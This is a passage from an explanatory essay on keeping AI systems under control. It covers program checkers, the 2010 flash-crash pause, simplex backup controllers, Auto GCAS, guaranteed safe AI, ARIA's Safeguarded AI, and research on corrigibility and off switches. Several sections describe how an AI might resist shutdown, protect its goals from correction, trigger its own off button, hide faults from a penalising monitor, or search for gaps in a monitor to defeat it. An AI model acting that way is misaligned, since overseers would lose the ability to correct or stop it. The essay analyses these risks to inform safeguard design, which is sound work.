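which means that it allows everything it must and nothing unsafe. The halting problem makes it impossible for A to equal P, but there may be plenty of room between O and P. The Linux operating system already has a checker like this for small programs that extend its core. It admits a program only if it can prove the program safe.

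Alfonseca and colleagues accept that practical checkers can be approximate, and conclude that people must then live with a small rate of error. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general procedure for certifying a highly capable AI can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use all at once. A checker that refuses whatever it can't clear gives up completeness, but it can ensure that its only errors are needless refusals.

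A rule that stops every unsafe program can also stop many safe ones. Pérez-Acle applied the crudest such rule to every program in a family of very simple ones, refusing any program that contained the forbidden instruction anywhere. The rule allowed 71.9 per cent of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

A time limit also makes checking possible, since a checker can run a program in isolation for the full time and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run a faster checker on itself, then use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

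Programs that defeat a checker in this way are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. A test that ran the longest programs for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results are reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI that writes programs to get past the checker, which is the case tripwires are supposed to cover.

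The theorem also allows for alarms that work while a program is running. A monitor can block the instruction to open the safe without predicting whether the program will ever reach it. However, the monitor has to detect the forbidden act, and "open the safe" is much easier to detect than "harm people". Even if no alarm has gone off so far, the program's next step could still be forbidden. Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring something visible before a risky action, such as a signed statement published by the program. A monitor can confirm that this statement exists, even though it can never confirm that the program will always behave well.

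### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The response to an alarm must not do more harm than the fault. Financial markets provide a well-documented case of an automatic stop that worked. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

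A large investor was using a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which rise and fall with the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a research paper on high-speed trading, the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth about $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Any further sale could have pushed the price down sharply and set off more automatic sales.

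At that moment, a safeguard called Stop Logic at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised, then rose by nearly 4 per cent in the next three minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program that had been selling before the pause kept selling until 2:51, even as the market rose. But more people and programs were now willing to buy.

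The pause was safe because nothing got worse during those five seconds, and nobody depends on trading a contract from one second to the next. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), adds that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, so buyers had time to return before the next sale. The restart rule could also be simple. Trading resumed after a fixed time without anyone's approval, and the safeguard could have paused it again if necessary.

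The speed of the response mattered too. Drum (2010), writing in *Mother Jones*, found it a little frightening that events were no longer happening at human speed. A committee that had to meet before stopping the market would have acted far too late.

CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one case can't show that prices would have kept falling without it. But the timing fits the official explanation well, and the pause did little harm even if the market would have recovered by itself. However, it covered only the E-Mini. A second crisis began in individual companies' shares at about 2:45, and some sold for a penny. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

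An AI that only answers questions can usually pause in the same way, since a reader can wait for the next answer. Stopping is more complicated for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, because some records may be in neither the old system nor the new one. An AI flying an aircraft can't just stop, so its alarm has to switch control to a backup that can keep the aircraft in the air.

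## Can a simple backup controller keep a general intelligence safe?

In a simplex architecture, a monitor called the decision module hands the machine to the baseline controller when the advanced controller misbehaves. The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

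### Why the backup should be simple

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the example of sorting a list. Suppose programmers have a slow program that they have proved always sorts correctly, and a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. They can run the fast program but only let it move items around, so it can't add, delete or change any. A short check then confirms that the items are in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that a person could even take the fast program's place.

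Controlling a machine is harder, because a monitor often can't check whether a steering command is right. But it may be able to check whether the baseline controller could still rescue the machine afterwards. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without proof that they are right.

The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is sophisticated, while its secondary software uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had understood for decades. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary software can handle.

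Engineers could instead build several sophisticated controllers and let them vote. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois based on Sha's, shows why this can be a poor use of money. The slides model the probability that a program runs without failure for a time t as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose a controller that takes the whole budget runs for ten years on average before it fails. It has a 90 per cent chance of getting through one year. If the engineers split the budget between three equally complex versions, each has only a 74 per cent chance, and the chance that at least two of them still work is 83 per cent. If they spend half the budget on the complex controller and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex, the chances are 82 and 98 per cent, and at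 least one of the two works with a probability of 99.6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two programs fail independently and that the monitor always picks the one that works. The monitor therefore has to be simple and reliable too.

### When the monitor has to take over

The baseline controller can only rescue a machine that isn't already beyond rescue. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region R, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe. Let U be the set of unsafe states, β(s) the baseline controller's action in state s, and f(s, a) the state that follows when a controller takes action a. Then R is the largest set for which

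R ∩ U = ∅, and s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

No state in R is unsafe, and the baseline controller keeps the system in R once it starts there. The monitor must switch to the baseline controller whenever the advanced controller proposes an action a for which f(s, a) lies outside R.

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s². The braking distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. A monitor that waited until the gap had shrunk to 40 metres could be too late. If it checks the car only every 0.5 seconds, the advanced controller has up to half a second between checks to move the car closer to the wall or speed it up.

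Suppose the advanced controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In half a second, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over at any check where the gap is less than 10.25 + 44.1 metres, about 54 metres in total. If it let the car continue with a gap of 40 metres, the car could hit the wall at 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

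If the monitor checks only every two seconds, the required gap grows to about 102 metres, and the advanced controller spends much less time in charge. The required gap also depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor that uses the 54-metre rule may let it hit the wall at about 34 km/h.

### The fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force uses a similar idea on its F-16 fighter jets, with a human pilot in place of the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost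 three quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

The laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page. Popular Science describes two cases in which pilots passed out from the force of a manoeuvre over a Nevada training range. The software took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the climb and helped recover the aircraft.

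These are strong results, although a count of successful rescues leaves out the times the system failed or pulled up unnecessarily. The system works because its task is narrow. It has to determine where the ground is and how sharply the jet can climb, but not whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or confused.

The monitor can also wait until the last possible second to take over, as it did in an early rescue reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, when the pilot was diving steeply to attack a target. Intervening earlier would leave more room for error but would also interrupt more attacks that were going well.

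According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system. This makes sense for a trained pilot who can see that the system is wrong. But an untrusted AI could use the same override to defeat the safeguard, so engineers would have to remove the override, and then the AI couldn't correct the safeguard's mistakes.

### Giving control back to a neural network

In the original simplex architecture, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. That is safe, but wasteful if the advanced controller made only one mistake. Phan and colleagues instead let a neural network continue to propose actions while the baseline controller runs the machine. They simulate what each proposed action would have done and train the network to avoid those that would have been unrecoverable. The monitor returns control to the network when, for example, a simulation of the next several steps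 shows that the monitor wouldn't have to intervene again.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum upright. In one, the baseline controller replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the unrecoverable action itself. They then tested the trained networks from 1,000 starting positions, for up to 500 steps each. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. The networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs without proposing one.

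The likely reason is that a network can't learn to avoid a mistake if someone always fixes it before it counts. But penalizing a system for triggering the monitor can also teach it to hide a problem instead of removing it. The risk is small for a pendulum because the monitor's test is based on the physics of falling over. With a more general AI, the monitor could only measure something that usually accompanies danger.

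### A backup that nobody has verified

A verified baseline controller can be hard to build. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues show how to do without one in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) At each step, the backup must propose a complete plan that begins with the advanced controller's next command and ends somewhere safe. For a car, the plan might be "accelerate for half a second as requested, then steer to the side of the road and stop".

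The monitor checks the plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and lets the advanced controller carry out its command. If the plan is unsafe, or the backup fails to produce one in time, the monitor follows the plan it stored at the previous step. So as long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In one, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach targets on the opposite side, and none collided. In the other, 15 F-16s flew towards the same point and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart, even though the backup was a set of neural networks that the researchers knew to be unsafe by themselves.

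This looks promising for AI, since one AI could write the emergency plans for another without people having to trust either. But the monitor must now prove that an entire plan is safe before the next step, which is harder. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't easy, and the check also requires an accurate model of the aircraft or robots.

### A pendulum and a rover

Sha writes that engineers using real equipment must also verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it still works when other parts fail. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tried to meet these conditions on a pendulum and a small rover, each with a neural network as the advanced controller.

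They ran the neural network and the safety software on the same chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The neural network had no direct access to the motors. It could only send commands to the safety software, which decided whether to use them.

For the pendulum, the monitor calculated an instability index from two angles and two speeds. The backup should be able to recover the pendulum as long as the index is below 1. The monitor switched to the backup when the index reached 1 and returned control only when it fell to 0.1, so that control didn't switch back and forth. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the backup took over and steadied it.

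The neural network had to answer every 4 milliseconds, and its slowest answer took 3.98. Partly because of such limits, Nesti and colleagues left out a step that the guarantee requires. Their monitor checked the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one, much like a car monitor that waits until the gap is 40 metres. They explain that their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and that the omission never caused a failure in their tests. This is good evidence that the pendulum was stable in practice, but it isn't a proof.

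The rover drove along a corridor and measured distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. Nesti and colleagues had to find these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. The researchers also simulated a cyberattack by doubling the neural network's speed commands. The rover swerved more and the monitor slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a collision.

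The attack was mild because it only multiplied a number. A real attacker might have looked for a weak point, such as the side walls. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety margins there small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger margins would have caused many needless stops.

### A robot arm, a coding agent and a government adviser

The simplex architecture needs five things, which these machines mostly provide: a model of the environment, a definition of a safe state, a backup controller that can take over, a monitor that reacts before harm occurs, and an advanced controller that doesn't search for gaps in the monitor's model. The table shows how far three other systems meet these requirements: a robot arm that welds car doors, an AI agent that maintains a company's software, and an AI that advises a government on economic policy.

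| Requirement | Robot arm | Coding agent | Government adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Yes | Inside a closed test system | No |
| Definition of a safe state | Yes | In part | No |
| Backup that can do the job | Usually | Often | For slow decisions |
| Monitor faster than the harm | Yes | If it checks each command first | Only before anyone reads the answer |
| Controller that doesn't search for gaps | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |

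The monitor needs a model of the AI's environment, and some environments are easier to model than others. Engineers know how heavy a robot arm is and how fast its motors can move it, and they can put a fence around it. A coding agent that works on an isolated copy of a company's software also has a fairly simple environment, because the computer can record every file the agent changes. The environment becomes much harder to model once the software reaches customers, because they may use it in unexpected ways. For an AI that advises a government, the monitor would have to predict how ministers, employers and voters will react to each recommendation, and nobody has a model that can do this reliably.

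A safe state for the arm could mean that it never moves while a person is inside the fence. For the coding agent, a monitor can check that no customer records have disappeared and that no data has been sent outside the company. But the agent could add a back door to the software and still pass both checks.

Economic advice is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer could use a measurable substitute, such as an unemployment rate below 6 per cent, but the adviser could then satisfy the monitor by recommending that the government stop counting people who have given up looking for work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

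As a backup, the arm can usually lock its joints and wait. The company can restore yesterday's copy of its files, but this won't undo the leak of a password the agent has already sent to a stranger. The adviser's natural backup is the civil servants who gave the advice before. They can take over if the government has months to decide, but perhaps not if a bank is collapsing and only the AI understands its accounts.

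The backup also limits what the advanced controller may do even when nothing is wrong. A general AI would have to keep the world in a state that its backup can manage, just as the 777 should stay within conditions that the older control laws can handle. Suppose the AI proposes a tax system that is fairer and cheaper than the current one but so complicated that only the AI can run it. A strict monitor would have to reject it, because the civil servants who serve as the backup could no longer take over.

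The monitor for a robot arm can react within milliseconds. A coding agent may issue thousands of commands in an hour, but the operating system can hold each one until the monitor approves it, so the monitor doesn't have to be fast. Slow harm is harder to prevent, such as when the monitor lets through a back door that an attacker may not use until a year later.

An answer from the adviser takes effect when someone reads it. If the adviser persuades a minister that a neighbouring country is about to attack, the minister will still believe it after control switches to the civil servants. A monitor therefore has to check the answer before releasing it, as the guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal would. The problem is then, once again, to predict what readers will do.

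Sha's sorting system is safe even if the fast program is malicious, because the check covers everything that matters about a sorted list. The 54-metre rule also allows for the worst the advanced controller could do, but only within the monitor's model, which leaves out wet roads. Suppose a monitor's model is dangerously wrong in one state out of a million. A controller that reaches 1,000 random states a day will take almost three years on average to encounter one of these states, while a controller that searches for them might find one on the first day.

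The neural network in the pendulum experiment couldn't do this, since it only received four numbers and returned one. A capable coding agent has learned what a monitor is and may be able to find bugs in it. Strong isolation would help. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites an American defence project in which mathematically verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including while running on a helicopter with people on board. But even perfect isolation only prevents an AI from altering the monitor. The AI could still find a harmful action that the monitor classifies as safe.

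Engineers can sometimes avoid these problems by limiting the machine that carries out the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Such a machine wouldn't make them whether the order came from an AI, a terrorist or a scientist whom an AI had misled. Like Auto GCAS, it works without identifying who is in charge. This approach can't prevent harms such as a trade war, because starting one doesn't depend on a machine that could be limited in this way.

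### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Omohundro, make the most ambitious attempt to extend these guarantees to advanced AI. In their approach, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. The proof could set an upper limit on the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out.

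Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance because testers may miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

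"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands, through a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have checked, to a model that researchers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked.

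In the self-driving car example, the specification is a rulebook covering collisions and traffic laws, and the world model describes roads, weather and other drivers. While the car is moving, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If it predicts that they will fail, it switches to a backup that has to follow fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions. This improves on the simple braking example because a monitor that detected the rain could increase the safe distance before the car needed it.

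The world model doesn't have to be perfect, but small errors add up. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and the car takes two steps a second. After 10,000 steps, or 83 minutes of driving, the guaranteed probability is 37 per cent. The real probability may be much higher, since most errors won't cause a crash. To guarantee 99 per cent for the same drive, the model could be wrong only about once in a million steps.

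People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This could work well for traffic, but if any pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a car that needs 54 metres to stop has to slow down for everyone standing near the kerb.

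The drawback could be much greater for an AI that advises a government. If the model allows a minister to react to advice in any way, almost any advice could lead to disaster, so the verifier would reject almost all of it. If the model leaves out foolish reactions, the proof doesn't cover them. Guaranteed safe AI would usefully make this choice visible, but somebody would still have to decide which reactions the model should include.

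### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that no world model will ever be accurate enough. They say the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. They also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both points are fair, although an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

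Their remaining reply is that an AI can only carry out a complicated plan to take over the world if it can predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible too. This clever argument doesn't show that people could understand or check the model, because the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of numerical weights. It also doesn't cover an AI that causes a disaster because its predictions are bad.

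Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a similar doubt in *Alignment with Awakening*, the podcast's 2026 interview with Dalrymple. Labenz felt that using a world model only moved his uncertainty from the AI to the world model. He also had trouble seeing how small proofs, such as one that an Amazon customer can't interfere with another's data, would add up to safety for society as a whole.

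Dalrymple replied that good scientific theories tend to be short, even when the machines engineers build with them are extremely complicated. An AI could write a proof that no human could follow, but the proof would rest on scientific assumptions that thousands of experts could check between them. The model also wouldn't need to predict everything. For example, it might be enough to prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, without forecasting each day's weather.

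This is a good answer for power grids and aircraft, where the relevant science is well established. It is much less convincing for the minister and the trade war, because economics and psychology have no comparably reliable theories. Dalrymple's examples are mostly physical. For instance, he suggests proving that an automated factory can produce only protective masks, which is easier than proving that whatever it produces is harmless.

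Dalrymple would also use the method to get answers from a superintelligence in a box. To get a design for a mask, for example, people would describe what they want and add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design fits. The AI would then have to prove that its design is the best one. A low-bandwidth oracle can still choose between the answers on its list, but this AI could only give the single correct answer or refuse, so it would have no room to hide a message. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind produce between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that even a successful version would leave out most of what people want from AI.

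### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that started in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its original director. It aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others that such AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine British research teams were to develop methods for giving AI systems numerical safety guarantees.

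The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the agency cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the programme because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. Ammann, who replaced him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

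ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but allowed existing projects to finish. The programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*, now lists cybersecurity as the main application. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Some of this work could make simplex architectures safer, for example by containing AI agents more reliably. Ammann's May 2026 plan still mentions a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a possible application. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

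The change of plan doesn't show that the mathematics failed. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the theory was on schedule and that he expected some useful tools by the end of 2027, though nobody could yet try out the world-modelling software. When he proposed the original idea in 2022, he thought it would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, thought it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple now thinks even five to ten years is too slow, because the method would already have to be ready to prevent the release of a dangerous superintelligence.

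The larger problem is that a gatekeeper only protects people from the AI behind it. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but concluded that recent progress had proved this wrong. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Dalrymple no longer thinks it is politically feasible to get every major developer to use such a method, because he believes competition between the United States and China gives both sides too strong a reason to continue.

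Dalrymple now expects some AIs to go rogue and many others to be well behaved. He wants the well-behaved ones to use the programme's tools to build secure software, prove things to one another and work together to defend people. Unlike a simplex architecture, which is supposed to work even if nobody trusts the advanced controller, his new plan depends on there being enough AIs with good goals. Ammann's plan doesn't require people to trust AI blindly, but she expects its usefulness to depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. One of her open questions is whether developers will still be able to steer their most capable models in 2030.

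## Will an AI leave its alarms and off switch alone?

Tripwires and backup controllers only help if they can stop the AI. Engineers can make them faster and harder to tamper with, but the AI's goals determine how hard it will try to get around them. For example, a coding agent may never look for a bug that would let it disable its monitor if it gains nothing by doing so, but it may look for months if it gains a lot.

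Like the chess robot, an AI with almost any goal that takes time to achieve has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

An AI also has a reason to protect its goals from correction. Suppose the chess robot's programmers decide that it should teach children instead of trying to win. The change is bad by the robot's current goal, because the robot would win fewer games. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that this holds even if the robot knows that its programmers always meant it to teach, since knowing what they intended doesn't give it the same goal.

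Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It makes sure that people can still correct it after it changes itself or builds other AIs.

The simplest remedy is to penalise the AI for tampering. A 20-point penalty stopped the chess robot, but the robot had only one way to tamper, and its designers knew about it. Soares and colleagues argue that if an AI still gains by misleading people, it will search for ways to do so that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it is unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail. Engineers should remove the incentive to mislead rather than add a penalty to counteract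 it.

Researchers disagree about how many trained AIs would resist shutdown. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar consider an AI in a situation that never came up in training, where it can shut down or move to any of, say, nine states that it can keep returning to. If shutting down is best under some reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the nine states means that shutting down is no longer best, provided the AI is patient enough. Nine such swaps are possible, so if the AI is equally likely to have learned each reward function that fits its training, the chance that it prefers to shut down is at most about one in ten.

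In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, because it implies that training teaches an AI nothing about new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to the one-in-ten figure, but it doesn't show how well training on ordinary requests prepares a model for a shutdown that would ruin a long project.

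### Compensating the AI for shutdown

Designers could reward the AI for shutting down, but a fixed reward can give it a reason to interfere with its off switch. The chess robot expects 90 points if people leave it on. If a shutdown earns it 50 points, it has a reason to prevent one. If a shutdown earns it 150, it has a reason to cause one, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might misbehave until somebody presses it. Only a reward of 90 would remove both incentives, and the required reward changes whenever the robot's expected score does.

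Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a correction that adjusts itself. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would deal with the guard first. To remove its reason to do this, Armstrong replaces its original utility u, in the cases where it is stopped, with

v = u − E(u | stopped) + E(u | not stopped).

The second term subtracts what the AI expects to get if people stop it, and the third adds what it would have expected to get otherwise. In all other cases, v equals u.

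With a 20 per cent chance of being switched off before the first game, the chess robot's expected score was 72 points if it left the switch alone and 89.1 if it disabled the switch. With the correction, a shutdown is worth 0 − 0 + 90 = 90 points, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90. Disabling the switch now lowers the robot's expected score by 0.9 of a point.

The correction doesn't improve the robot's goals. Armstrong expects that an AI that decides to betray people would still do so, but probably without disarming the guard first, because that would complicate the plan. He also recommends triggering the detonator with a physically random event, such as a quantum measurement, because if the AI could work out in advance that it was certain to be stopped, calculating the third term would mean dividing zero by zero.

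### What the compensated robot neglects

Soares and colleagues tested a version of this idea against five requirements. The AI should shut down when somebody presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, build only other AIs that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Their version adds a separate goal for the time after the press. For example, the robot might get 1 point for shutting down and 0 for carrying on, plus a correction of 89 in either case. It then gets 90 points if it obeys and 89 if it doesn't, so it obeys.

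However, the robot has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it builds a helper to play some of its games, and making the helper obey the button would lower the robot's score by a hundredth of a point. Soares and colleagues prove that the robot won't give up even that. A penalty of 1,000 points for a helper that carries on after a shutdown wouldn't change this, because the correction always brings the robot's expected total up to what it would have been without a press, which cancels the penalty. For the same reason, the robot wouldn't give up any points to repair a broken button.

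The correction can also reward an AI for pressing its own button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the AI 10 points after tails as well. The arm raises the AI's expected score from 5 to 10 without making heads more likely. An AI that couldn't build an arm might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

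In Armstrong's later note *indifference utility functions*, the button occasionally fails, and the correction gives the AI the utility it would expect if somebody pressed the button and it failed. After tails, that is 0, so the arm no longer gains anything. But the AI now plans as if the button never works. A construction robot that will almost certainly be off by noon might start a concrete pour that it can't finish until evening. Soares and colleagues had already warned that Armstrong's approach can lead an AI to take bad gambles by acting on false beliefs.

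Shutdown is also hard to define when stopping at once could do harm. If a robot lifting a steel beam is allowed to make the site safe first, somebody has to decide what that includes and how long it can take. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all five requirements, and suspected that no simple combination of two goals could meet them all.

### Learning without learning to avoid the button

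Armstrong's correction needs an explicit utility function that designers can edit. Many AI systems instead learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and may learn to avoid interruptions in the same way. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. In a simplified version of the example, these interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch the boxes.

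Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to override the robot's own choice of action, so that the interruption looks like a decision by the robot to stop instead of an event in the world. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best action that the robot could take next.
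- **Sarsa** uses the value of the action that the robot actually takes next.

Once outside, the robot can carry a box for 1 point. Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1, even if the operator keeps stopping the robot there. Sarsa counts the forced stops and values it at 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning the robot eventually learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible, which is that the robot learns from the action it would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced on it.

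They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent system must resist interruption.

Even with these proofs, the button can't always work at first, because the agent needs to explore. In the schedule for the idealised agent, the probability that a press fails is 1/log(t + 1) at step t, so about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and it assumes that the designers chose the right reward for the task.

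Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether they could adapt methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers often train language models with such methods, so the proofs don't cover these models. Planned interruptions are another gap, because an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it can't prepare for them. For example, a robot that knows it will be off from two o'clock every night should put down what it is carrying at five to two.

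### A reason to want the off switch

Indifference at best stops the AI from caring about its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a reason for the AI to keep the switch. Their AI tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

Say the AI is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

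- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the action and waits, a person who knows what they want allows the good action and vetoes the bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does best by waiting, and it would lose 4 points by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI with this goal never gains by disabling the switch if the person always decides correctly. If the AI also thinks the action could be good or bad, it strictly prefers to keep the switch.

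Real people make mistakes. Let p be the AI's probability that the action is good, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e),

and acting at once is worth 20p − 10. If p is at least one half, waiting is better by 10(1 − p − e). The AI therefore waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI is.

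| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
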